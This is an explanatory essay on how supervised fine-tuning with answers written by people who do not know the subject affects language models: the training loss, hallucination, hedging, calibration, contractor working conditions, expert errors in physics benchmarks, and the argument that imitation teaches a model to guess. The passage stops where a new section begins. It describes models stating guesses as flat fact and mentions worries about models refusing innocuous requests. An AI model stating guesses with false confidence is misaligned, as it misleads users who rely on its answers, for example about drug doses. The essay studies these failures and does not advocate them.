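# Training language models on answers whose writers did not know the subject

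## What a written answer teaches a model

A large language model computes a probability for every word that might come next in a text. To build a chat assistant, companies first train a model to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The result is called a base model. They then train it further, partly on answers that people have written to sample questions, so that it replies to users instead of merely continuing their sentences. Many of these writers are contractors who answer whatever questions arrive, including questions on subjects they don't know well. A model might learn the facts or errors in such an answer, its confident manner, or the habit of answering whether or not one knows the answer.

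### From base model to assistant

Given a question, a base model may answer it, but it may also produce more questions or remark that the question is important, because all of these follow questions in ordinary text, as Goldberg (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B produces George W. Bush's name and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant made by training that base model further, replies in two sentences with the name and the dates of Bush's two terms. The further training mostly changed the text around the name, which is correct in both outputs.

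This change begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect demonstrations, which are prompts paired with written answers, and train the model to reproduce the answers. The person who wrote the answer is the demonstrator. Engineers who work on robots and games call this behavior cloning, since the learner copies a demonstrator's actions; in SFT the actions are words. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned its base model GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. Some of the prompts came from customers, so the contractors did not choose all the subjects. Humans no longer write most of this material. According to Lambert, sets of about 10,000 human-written examples were state of the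 art soon after ChatGPT appeared, but large sets written by other models now work best on most tasks. The demonstrator can therefore also be a model, and it may hold facts that the model being trained lacks.

Preference training usually follows SFT. People, or models in their place, compare finished answers, and further training makes the favored kind more likely. Reinforcement learning is usually part of that stage or comes after it. The model generates its own answers, and a score determines which ones training makes more likely.

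A person who writes an answer has to supply every word, including any name or number. InstructGPT's raters instead ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so they had to recognize bad answers but did not have to supply any facts. An ignorant writer can put a wrong number into the training text, and an ignorant rater may prefer the smoother of two wrong answers. Ratings also show a model what to avoid, which demonstrations do not. Lambert adds that later training stages can repair some of the noise in the demonstrations, so it is hard to tell whether SFT is responsible for a fault in a finished assistant, or for the absence of one.

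### The loss, worked on one answer

Suppose a contractor without medical training has to answer the question "What is the usual adult dose of corvadine?" Corvadine is a made-up drug whose correct dose, in this example, is 20 mg once a day. The contractor writes, "Take 20 mg daily."

SFT adjusts the model so that this text becomes a more probable reply to the question. Call the prompt *x* and the words of the answer *y*₁ to *y*_T. The quantity that training lowers, the loss, is

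$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The SFT loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each written word, given the prompt and the words before it. (Real systems work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The base model's training used the same formula, but SFT usually leaves the prompt's words out of the sum so that the model learns to produce answers and not questions.

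With some invented probabilities, the sum looks like this for the correct answer and for a wrong one, "Take 200 mg daily":

| Word | Probability | Negative log | Word | Probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 0.50 | 0.69 | Take | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 200 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| mg | 0.90 | 0.11 | mg | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| daily | 0.40 | 0.92 | daily | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| **Loss** | | **4.02** | **Loss** | | **5.63** |

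The wrong answer has the higher loss only because this model gave "200" a lower probability than "20". If it had given "200" the higher probability, the correct answer would have the higher loss. The loss depends only on the probability the model gives the written answer, and has no term for the true dose, the contractor's education, or whether they looked the number up. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) expresses the same loss as the gap between the model's probabilities and a target that gives probability 1 to the written word and 0 to every other word. If the contractor wrote "200", the target probability for "20" is 0.

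A model computes a raw score for each word and then converts the scores to probabilities. Under the formula, one training step raises the written word's score in proportion to one minus the word's current probability, which is 0.90 for "20" and 0.98 for "200". The step therefore raises the score slightly more for a wrong answer that contradicts what the base model learned than for a right answer that agrees with it.

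Still, one demonstration among thousands barely moves a large model. What accumulates is whatever the demonstrations have in common.

### Format, manner, facts, and when to answer

The answer "Take 20 mg daily" demonstrates four things: a short, direct format; a flat, certain manner, with no "usually" and no advice to check; a fact about corvadine; and the choice to answer when the contractor could have declined.

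A model learns the format of written answers easily, but the same answers also teach it other things. *What Broke & Why*, a practical account of post-training from 2026, reports that after a few thousand examples a model's output begins to look like the examples in layout and phrasing. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT as teaching when to answer, how much detail to give and how confidently to state it, while also requiring the model to produce particular facts. A developer who wants to teach only the behaviour also ends up training the model to produce those facts.

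Researchers disagree about how much of an answer's content and how much of its style a model retains. *LIMA* (2023), which fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 prompts and answers, proposed that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a wrong dose in a contractor's answer would do little damage as a fact, but the contractor's unearned certainty could spread to every subject. Lambert rejects the hypothesis as a general account because larger training sets and reinforcement learning change what models can do as well as how they sound. The disagreement is partly about definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) observes that terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" were never precisely defined in the hypothesis.

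The evidence on single facts partly supports *LIMA*. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) found that a model fits new facts in fine-tuning much more slowly than facts it already had, though it does fit them after enough passes over the data. A follow-up, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), separates the effects by measuring accuracy on three sets of questions. Training questions that the base model could already answer measure how well it has picked up the format, training questions it could not answer measure how well it has picked up new facts, and questions on known facts kept out of the training measure what it has lost. This division is useful, but it doesn't cover the manner of an answer or the decision to answer, which need separate tests.

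*What Broke & Why* also states that a model that copies a demonstrator can at best become as good as that demonstrator. This seems too strong for facts. A base model may already contain the dose that the contractor doesn't know, and the contractor's answers on other subjects may at worst teach it to state doses briefly. The limit is more plausible for judgment, such as knowing when a question is beyond you, because demonstrations may be the model's only examples of that judgment in an assistant's reply.

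### Hallucination, hedges, abstention and calibration

If the finished assistant tells a patient to take 200 mg of corvadine, it hallucinates, because it presents a false statement as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and mention a common alternative, output that has no basis in the training data or the prompt. The two definitions are compatible in their analysis because it assumes that the training data contain no errors. But if a contractor has written "200 mg" in a training answer, a model that repeats the dose hallucinates under the first definition and not under the second, since the falsehood has a basis in its training data.

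Ouyang and colleagues used "hallucination" more narrowly, to mean made-up information in tasks where the answer should come from a supplied text, such as summaries. They reported a rate of 21% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3. Those rates don't cover cases where the model must supply a dose from memory. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, would count only confident errors, so a wrong answer of "possibly 200 mg, but I am not sure" would be a mistake but not a hallucination.

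Some hallucinations have causes other than the demonstrators. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that we should expect a well-trained base model to produce some errors even if its training text contained none.

A hedge is wording that marks an answer as uncertain, such as "I think" or "probably". Linguists treat hedges as signals of how committed a speaker is to a statement's truth. The signal is unreliable in models, whose hedges often fail to match their internal confidence (*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, 2026). Abstention is declining to answer because one doesn't know the answer. In their survey *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) use the word more broadly to include refusals of harmful requests, and they treat a hedged answer as partial abstention. The narrower usage separates two habits that a contractor could teach independently,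 since someone might hedge every answer and never decline to give one.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. The confidence may be a figure that the model states or one that researchers compute from its probabilities. If a model gives 100 answers about doses, each with 90% confidence, it is well calibrated on them when 90 are right and overconfident by 30 percentage points when 60 are right. A well-calibrated model may still be unable to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answer to trust. A contractor who ends every reply with "I may be wrong" sets a similar example for the model, because the caveat doesn't distinguish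 the doubtful answers from the reliable ones.

### Who knows what

There is a knowledge mismatch if the demonstrator knew the dose but the base model had not learned it, or the reverse.

A model's answers vary with the wording of the question and with chance, so finding out what it knows takes repeated testing. Gekhman and colleagues put each question to the base model after ten different sets of worked examples, taking its most likely answer and 16 random samples each time. They called a fact unknown if the right answer never appeared. Becker and colleagues split longer answers into single claims, generated five probing questions for each claim, and sampled two replies to each question. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions drew a supporting reply and no more than two drew a contradicting one. On 3,468 prompts with crowd-written answers, about 79% of the claims that called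 for knowledge counted as known for Qwen 3 4B, a small base model.

An incompetent demonstration is an answer on a subject its writer has not mastered. The contractor may write a wrong dose, guess the right one, look it up, or admit to not knowing. The table compares these answers with that of a pharmacist who knows the dose.

| The demonstrator | The base model knows the dose | The base model does not know it | Coverage by experiments |
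|---|---|---|---|
| Knows: "20 mg" | Practice in stating a fact it holds | A true fact that it lacks | Good |
| Does not know, writes "200 mg" | A falsehood against what it holds | A falsehood with nothing to oppose it | Thin; mostly planted errors |
| Does not know, guesses "20 mg" | Same text as the pharmacist's | Same text as the pharmacist's | Indirect |
| Does not know, looks up "20 mg" | Much the same, perhaps with more detail | A true fact that it lacks | Indirect |
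| Does not know, writes "I'm not sure, ask a pharmacist" | Withholding what it could have told | An admission that fits | Hardly any |

Most of the experiments concern true facts that the model lacks, and the argument that imitation teaches guessing also depends on this case. The results may not apply to wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues considered using invented facts as new knowledge but decided against it because they were concerned that false facts might behave differently from real ones. The claim-by-claim test of Becker and colleagues compares a claim with what the base model recalls but does not check whether the claim is true, so it can classify both a volunteer's mistake and an obscure truth as unknown.

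A single lucky guess needs no separate experiment, because its text is identical to the pharmacist's answer and so produces the same loss and the same change to the model. But a contractor who guesses doses and is right one time in five also supplies four wrong answers for every correct one. Looked-up answers are closer to the pharmacist's, but a search engine lets writers add details well beyond what they or the model would have produced unaided, which probably makes knowledge mismatch more common.

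Researchers usually study the effect of wrong answers by deliberately adding them to the training data. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on mixtures of correct and deliberately incorrect answers, and found that the models approached the performance of the original gpt-4o only when at least 90% of the data was correct. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to reproduce particular student misconceptions, and the models became less accurate at solving problems correctly unless the researchers mixed in correct examples. These results are good evidence that wrong demonstrations can do damage, but weaker evidence about contractors, whose mistakes are the ones a layperson finds plausible and make up an unknown share of their answers.

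There is the least evidence about what an honest hedge teaches. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports the nearest experiment, in which some answers to trivia questions were replaced with "I don't know". When the replacements were made on questions the base model tended to get wrong, the fine-tuned model said "I don't know" more often as new questions became less familiar to it. When the same number of replacements were made at random, how often it said so did not depend on familiarity. A contractor's admissions fit neither case, because they follow what the contractor does not know, which overlaps with what the model does not know only where the same facts are obscure to both. A base model whose training text included pharmacology handbooks may well have learned the dose of corvadine, in which case "ask a pharmacist"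 trains it to withhold an answer it knows.

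## Who writes the answers, and how well people do outside their field

Whether a contractor ever writes "I'm not sure, ask a pharmacist" depends partly on whom the company hires, what its instructions reward, and whether the contractor notices the gap in their own knowledge. OpenAI published a fairly full account of how it hired and instructed the people behind InstructGPT. For later models, the evidence here comes from journalists and a union, and it mostly concerns people who rate answers rather than write them.

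### InstructGPT's contractors

OpenAI found contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI to write the demonstrations and rank the model's answers. Ouyang and colleagues describe four screening steps. Candidates first flagged sensitive passages and then ranked model answers, and OpenAI compared both sets of judgments with those of its own researchers, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement for each. Researchers then graded the candidates' written replies to a few delicate prompts from 1 to 7, with a soft cutoff of 6. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

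Someone who knew no medicine, law or chemistry could pass all four steps of the test. It fits OpenAI's purpose, which was to find people who would recognize sensitive material and respond to it well. Of the nineteen contractors who answered a survey about themselves, two had finished high school, ten had an undergraduate degree, seven had a master's degree and none had a doctorate. The group was well educated, but a master's degree in economics, for example, would not help someone answer a question about a drug dose.

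The answers to most prompts didn't depend on one particular fact. Among the customer prompts that OpenAI used for rankings, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing, 11.2% asked for ideas, and 12.4% were open questions, the category that would include the question about corvadine. If the prompts for demonstrations had the same mix, about 1,600 of the 13,000 were open questions. Emails and essays contain factual claims too, so a writer's ignorance could do harm there, but it probably mattered on a minority of prompts.

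The instructions may have mattered more than the screening. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation of the models. Contractors could skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, but "What is the usual adult dose of corvadine?" is clear. A contractor who doesn't know the dose and puts helpfulness first has a reason to write some number, because admitting ignorance looks less helpful. OpenAI was aware of this conflict. Ouyang and colleagues mention work on letting the model refuse some requests to stay truthful, and the worry that it might then refuse innocuous ones too.

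Raters also need to know the subject. The guidelines for the final evaluation include the example of a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. Clinton has not been to jail, so a good answer corrects the premise, and a reply that the matter is "not totally clear" counts as misleading. A rater has to know this fact to recognize the problem with the hedged reply.

OpenAI measured how often contractors agreed with one another, which is easier than measuring whether they were right. The screened contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, whom OpenAI hired without screening to see whether the results would carry over to other people, agreed on 77.3%. The screening therefore did not visibly make raters more consistent. Agreement also does not show that raters knew the subject, because two people with the same misconception will agree.

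None of this shows that the contractors made the model less truthful. On TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. That result also reflects the training on rankings, so it doesn't rule out harm from the demonstrations.

### Contractors for Google and OpenAI

In December 2024 Google changed the rules for people who rate the answers of its model Gemini through GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the internal guidance, which the news site TechCrunch had seen. Under the old rule, raters skipped a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". Under the new one, they were not to skip prompts that required specialized knowledge, but to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they did not know the field.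 They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful enough to require a special consent form. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche cardiology question, which a rater with no scientific background could once have skipped but now could not. One contractor objected that skipping had been a way to get the task to someone better.

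The rule applies to rating answers, not writing them. Google replied that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and that, in aggregate, they help the company measure how well its systems work. It added that raters judge style and format as well as content. That is partly reasonable, since a person who knows no cardiology can still see that an answer ignored the requested format. But if aggregated ratings help Google choose between two versions of a model, they affect which version people use. The notes are the better safeguard because Google could use them to set aside ratings from people who did not know the field, though demonstrations carry no such notes.

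OpenAI's contractors face a different pressure, which is to avoid using AI. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, drew on internal documents and interviews with anonymous contractors. Hundreds of people on one project read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and critique the replies. Across OpenAI's projects, the contractors can number more than ten thousand. Several lost their jobs for using AI to do the work, which one contractor called "pretty much the one thing" that gets people removed quickly. Other contractors review the work and watch for repeated words, certain punctuation habits and suspicious speed. These signs don't measure accuracy, so reviewers looking for them could miss a false statement in plain human prose.

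The work Cox describes is again mostly rating, with some written critique. If the same enforcement applies where people write demonstrations, it could encourage guessing. A contractor who doesn't know the dose of corvadine would risk dismissal by asking a chatbot and risk much less by guessing in their own words, although the chatbot might well have the right number. When contractors paste in a chatbot's text undetected, the demonstration was written by a model, even if the records credit a person.

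Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose between answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Random choices tend to cancel out over many raters, so a few people who have stopped caring may do less harm to a large set of ratings than honest mistakes that most laypeople share, which do not cancel out.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey published in September 2025 by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, covers 160 data workers in the United States and includes 15 long interviews. 87% of the workers said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Among those whose tasks had an estimated completion time, more than half felt the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. The median wage was $15 an hour.

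The 87% does not measure how many people answer questions outside their field. A worker can know the subject well but lack training in the company's rating scheme, or the reverse. The respondents also did several kinds of work, including judging the quality of Google search results, and a union's survey may attract people with grievances. The figure on time is easier to apply. Looking up a dose takes longer than guessing it, so a tight time estimate encourages guessing, whether the person is writing an answer or checking one.

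AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that such conditions lead to riskier AI systems. Showing that the conditions caused a fault in a trained model would require knowing three things the workers can't see: how many bad answers survived review, what share of the training data those answers accounted for, and whether the base model had already learned the right facts.

### Whether people notice what they don't know

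Google's rule depends on raters being able to tell which parts of an answer they understand. Writers also need this ability to hedge honestly in a demonstration.

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested 249 people on multiple-choice logic questions, each about a short paragraph, with advice available from an AI system. Participants also estimated their own scores, and those in the lowest-scoring quarter tended to guess too high, a pattern psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since someone at the bottom of a scale has more room to guess too high than too low. Those who overestimated their scores also relied on the AI's advice less than others did. Whatever causes the overestimate, a writer who overrates their own answer for a training set doesn't hedge it and probably feels less need to look anything up.

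It isn't clear how far this carries over to questions of fact. In a logic puzzle, all the information is on the page, so a wrong answer can feel like a right one. But someone who has never heard of the drug corvadine knows that they don't know the dose. Self-assessment probably fails more often on half-familiar subjects, such as nutrition or common legal rights, where a layperson already believes a common misconception.

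People can learn to judge their own performance more accurately. In a study by He and colleagues, some participants took a tutorial that showed them the correct answers and explained why their own choices had been wrong. Their estimates of their own performance became much more accurate, and people who had overrated themselves made better use of the AI's advice. The gain in actual performance was not statistically significant. People who had underrated themselves used the AI's advice less well and scored lower once they learned how good they were. If a company trained its contractors this way, some might express doubt in more appropriate places, but others might become overconfident. The company would also need correct answers for the tutorial in every subject on which it wanted the contractors to know their limits.

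Another approach is to select people who already know their limits. *Design and Evaluation of Crowd-sourcing Platforms Based on Users Confidence Judgments* (2022) describes an earlier system in which candidates take a test and then estimate what percentage they got right. The system recruits people whose estimates are reasonably accurate, as well as people who perform well. OpenAI's fourth screening step also relied on self-assessment, but contractors only named the topics they felt comfortable with, which would not reveal overconfidence. Stated confidence is a poor guide when nobody checks it. In one comparison described in the same paper, weighting votes by unchecked confidence produced more errors than a simple majority vote.

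Many commissioners of data work use neither method. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), a study of their practices, criticizes the improvised qualification tasks they use to choose workers and argues that such practices lower data quality.

In at least one case, people without special training did fine. In *Lessons Learned from an Experiment in Crowdsourcing Complex Citizen Engineering Tasks* (2014), workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk did slightly better than graduate students on a set of engineering tasks. The comparison used the most common answer in each group and left out workers who had not finished all 13 tasks or had left more than ten answers blank. Of the 39 who finished, 71% had at least a college degree.

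Majority voting explains much of such a result. Suppose 15 workers answer a question with two possible answers, and each is independently right 60% of the time. The majority is then right about 79% of the time. One person normally writes each demonstration, so about 60% of the answers in a training set of this kind would be right. Even a vote would not help when most people hold the same wrong belief.

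### Mistakes in answers by specialists

The obvious alternative to a crowd worker is a specialist, and recent audits of physics tests give a rough idea of how often specialists make mistakes in their own field. A test item is a question with a reference answer. This is the same form as a demonstration, so a developer could train on it unchanged.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, reviewed six widely used physics benchmarks because leading models' low scores did not match physicists' experience of using them. Professors and graduate researchers took problems from their own subfields. For each answer marked wrong, they first checked whether the question was well posed and the reference answer correct. If so, they checked whether the model had made a mistake or the grading program had failed to recognize a correct answer. On one benchmark, the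 grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

Faulty questions or reference answers accounted for 63% of the cases. Of 250 answers that had counted as wrong, only 12 contained a genuine physics error by the model, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). Experts had written the questions for three of the six benchmarks, and these are the ones that bear on specialists' reliability:

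| Benchmark | Questions before review | Questions kept | GPT-5.6 Sol's score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49, of which 29 repaired | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The most informative row is CMT-Benchmark, where reviewers found problems in 60% of a set built by specialists in condensed matter theory, repairing 29 of its 50 questions and dropping one. Often the repair supplied a boundary condition or convention that had seemed too obvious to the writer to mention, so a repair did not always mean that the answer was false. Such omissions also harm training, because the model learns to give one definite answer to a question that does not determine it.

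The other two rows are weaker evidence about the experts. For HLE-Physics, the reviewers looked only at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, where bad reference answers are concentrated. For CritPt, they had no access to the official answers, so they derived their own. GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 82.6% against the reviewers' answers before anyone had repaired a question, so most of the rise on CritPt came from the change in grading.

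As a model improves, wrong reference answers make up a larger share of its apparent failures. Suppose that 5 of 100 reference answers are wrong. A model that solves half of the sound questions misses about 48 of them, so the 5 faulty items are a small share of its apparent failures. A model that solves 95% of the sound questions misses about 5, so half of its apparent failures are the experts' mistakes, even though the experts' error rate hasn't changed. The high share of faulty items in the audit therefore partly reflects how few real errors the models now make, and the 63% is not the rate at which physicists get physics wrong. The problems were also unusually hard. A physicist who explains the seasons to a child, or a pharmacist who states a common dose, will make far fewer errors.

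### Current models and the experts who would teach them

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, allows a direct comparison between models and physicians. Its roughly 48,000 grading points cover communication, instruction-following, accuracy, understanding of context and completeness. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that, in the comparison using models from September 2024, physicians who wrote without help scored lowest, while physicians who could edit a model's answer improved it. By April 2025, unedited answers from two newer models, GPT-4.1 and o3, scored higher than the physicians' answers.

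In the first comparison, physicians were still useful demonstrators, but mainly as editors. Model drafts that doctors had corrected were better training material than answers the doctors wrote themselves. The later result doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 knew more medicine than a doctor. As The Decoder points out, physicians don't normally write like chatbots, and a brief reply loses points for completeness even when it is correct. GPT-4.1 also did the grading, including of its own answers. OpenAI found that its grades agreed with physicians' grades about as often as physicians agreed with each other, which makes the grading credible, but the scores still reflect more than accuracy.

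A more recent physics comparison, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), avoids both problems because every question has a numerical answer that is hard to guess. Specialists contributed 50 unpublished questions from their own areas. Many adapted a calculation from one of their recent papers, changing a parameter so that nobody could look up the result. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model with access to the web and to tools for writing and running programs, answered 49 of the 50 correctly at an average cost of under $3.

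Its first score was lower, initially in the late eighties, according to the physicist Suvrat Raju, who coordinated the project with a colleague and is quoted in Tabarrok (2026), *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*. When the team looked into the apparent mistakes, the models, and Astra in particular, kept labelling the experts' answers as wrong. The team went back to the experts, who found subtle errors in their own calculations. Chandra and colleagues report that in every such case Astra's answer matched the corrected solution.

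If those corrections explain the whole rise to 98%, about five of the 50 original solutions were wrong, even though specialists wrote them and chose the problems from their own areas. The true error rate may be higher, since the check could find a mistake only where a model disagreed with the expert. Some of the experts had also used AI tools, so the figure does not show how often experts make mistakes unaided. Still, a developer who had used the original solutions as demonstrations would have trained the model to repeat the experts' mistakes instead of giving correct results it could already derive.

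The problems also show how narrow a specialist's field is. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, without AI, a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less and an expert in an adjacent specialty considerably longer. They did not test this on anyone, but the examples make it believable. One problem concerns black holes and branes in a curved spacetime, another the topology of electron systems, and a third the flow of a fluid over a flat plate. A specialist in one of these is unlikely even to know the terminology of the other two. Raju, who had helped write the paper that the black hole calculation came from, took about a day to adapt it. The team estimates that other experts would have needed several days before today's AI tools existed, and that only a few would have had the right background.

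The models have no comparable boundary. Without web access, Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 each still solved 46 problems, many of which depend on formulas that are in the research literature but not in the prompt. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized large parts of that literature. In the corvadine example, the model may now have the right dose even when the pharmacist is slightly off.

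This changes who counts as an expert demonstrator. In 2022 a company could reasonably call anyone who knew more than most people an expert, because that person usually also knew more than GPT-3. Now, for a question with one checkable answer, the demonstrator should be compared with the model in training, and a specialist who knows more than most people may still know less than the model. But a small model still lacks many facts that a pharmacist knows. Training experiments would have to test whether a weaker demonstrator's answers harm a strong model or still teach it something useful.

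Experts keep an advantage in the work that comes before and after the calculation. Chandra and colleagues report that current models, when asked to invent problems, dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting, and are poor at switching to a simpler, equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard. They base this on experience, without measurements. There is also some evidence that experts have an advantage in judging questions. Without web access, Astra rejected two solvable problems as impossible, while the physicists in the Yale-led audit could spot and supply an assumption missing from a question. Deciding whether a question has an answer, and what it would take to get one, is close to the habit that a good hedge demonstrates. An expert's example may be more useful there than another correct number.

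### Hiring specialists

AI companies and their suppliers have been recruiting people with credentials for some time. Two of the contractors who spoke to Cox worked for Mercor, a company that finds people to review ChatGPT-related material. Mercor told Cox that it hires its experts "for their expertise and judgement" and removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. Both parts of that policy make sense if the aim is to get something the model doesn't already have, because a specialist who submits a chatbot's answer adds none of their own expertise.

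People hired for AI training may be given work that doesn't match their credentials. In June 2024 The Christian Science Monitor interviewed Mariangela Mihai, an assistant professor of anthropology who had taken AI training work hoping for a career in AI ethics. Mihai and others said that recruiters had misled them. About 90 contracting firms were involved, many of them competing to supply GlobalLogic, whose raters later lost the right to skip unfamiliar prompts. An anthropologist who has to judge an answer about cardiology is a layperson in that field, despite having a doctorate. Some of the work in Cox's report, such as checking that ChatGPT does not flatter its users or present itself as human, requires judgment and reading skill but no particular degree.

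So how much a specialist helps depends on which prompts they get. A pharmacist who gets the corvadine question will probably answer it correctly. One who gets a question about contract law is no better placed than the untrained contractor, and may be more confident. A company can narrow the gap by giving the writer a reliable source, or it can send each prompt to someone in the right field. Ansari and colleagues took the second approach for their audit, with a large team of mostly physicists at one university. They still reviewed only 56 of CritPt's 70 problems, because they did not have the people or the expertise for the rest.

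## The argument that imitation teaches guessing

A company that sends the corvadine question to a pharmacist gets a correct answer for its training data. Several AI researchers have argued that even a correct answer can teach a model to make things up. The pharmacist writes "Take 20 mg daily" because they know the dose. A model that doesn't know the dose can still learn to state one just as confidently.

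### A guess in place of a known fact

Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, made the argument about behavior cloning in general, a year before ChatGPT appeared. Goldberg and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied it to chat assistants in 2023. It needs four premises:

- The demonstrator's answer depends on a fact that the model lacks, and the prompt doesn't supply it.
- The demonstrator states the fact without hedging, as people do when they know something.
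- Training raises the probability of the written words, whatever the model knows.
- The model carries the pattern over to new questions instead of only storing each answer.

If all four hold, a model given a new question it can't answer will write a definite answer of the right kind, because the demonstrator would have done so.

In Gao's own example, a person with more common sense than the model seldom needs to ask a common-sense question, so a model that copies this person asks less often than it needs to. The model may also lack a skill rather than a fact. If a human is good at mental arithmetic and rarely uses a calculator, a model that is bad at arithmetic will copy the human and use one too rarely.

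The central step is a short calculation. Let *h* be the fact that the demonstrator knows and the model doesn't, here the dose, and let *x* be the written answer. The model can't see *h*, so the best it can do is to average over the possibilities:

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

*P(h)* is the probability the model gives to each possible dose, and *P(x | h)* is the probability that the pharmacist would write the answer *x* if that were the dose. Suppose the base model gives 40% to 20 mg, 30% to 50 mg and 30% to 200 mg. The pharmacist always writes "Take *h* mg daily", so *P(x | h)* is 1 for the sentence that names *h* and 0 for any other. The formula then gives "Take 20 mg daily" a probability of 40% and the other two sentences 30% each. Drawing an answer this way is equivalent to drawing a dose at random with the model's probabilities, then writing what the pharmacist would have written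 after looking up that dose.

Training pushes the model toward these probabilities. Suppose the model is equally unsure about many drugs, and its probabilities of 40, 30 and 30% match how often each candidate is right. Its average loss per answer is then 1.09. A model that put 90% on the most likely candidate and 5% on each of the others would have a loss of 1.84. One that put half its probability on "I'm not sure" and split the rest in the same proportions would have a loss of 1.78. Hedging raises the loss because the pharmacist never writes "I'm not sure", so any probability the model gives it is taken from answers the pharmacist does write.

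The sampled answers are wrong 66% of the time. The model gives the most likely dose in 40% of cases and is wrong in 60% of those, which accounts for 24 percentage points. It gives each of the other two doses in 30% of cases and is wrong in 70% of those, which adds 21 points each. A system that always gave the most likely dose would be wrong slightly less often, 60% of the time. In both cases, every answer is worded as flatly as one from a pharmacist who is always right.

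The model in this example is perfectly calibrated in one sense, because it gives 20 mg a probability of 40% and such answers are right 40% of the time. The miscalibration in Gao's title is in the wording of the answer, since the user sees one sampled sentence and not the probabilities behind it. Gao writes that the model will "silently roll the dice and then pretend nothing ever happened". A developer could in principle prevent this by putting everything the demonstrator knows into the prompt, but people rely on too much unstated knowledge for that to be practical. The developer would also have no way to tell when something was missing.

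Schulman's version is about question answering. According to The Decoder's report on the 2023 talk, Schulman pictured the facts in a base model as a graph, and fine-tuning as learning a function that turns the graph into answers. If a training question is about the genre of *Star Wars* and the graph already contains "sci-fi", the model learns to answer from the graph. If the question is about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film and the graph doesn't contain *Solo*, the model learns to answer without having the fact. The written answer is true in both cases, and the people who write it usually can't tell which case applies because they don't know what the graph contains.

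Goldberg limits the argument to questions that a model must answer from memory. It doesn't apply to summarizing or translating a supplied text, because the model and the demonstrator have the same information, or to writing a story, where invention is the task. Goldberg also distinguishes two possible results of training a model on an answer it doesn't know. The model may memorize that one question and answer, which is harmless but not very useful, or it may generalize and learn to make things up. Developers fine-tune models so that they will generalize, so by this argument more effective training does more damage.

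The problem remains when a model writes the demonstrations. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, since it holds fewer facts than ChatGPT. This prediction matters more than it did in 2023, because models now write most demonstrations.

### Taking the guess as evidence

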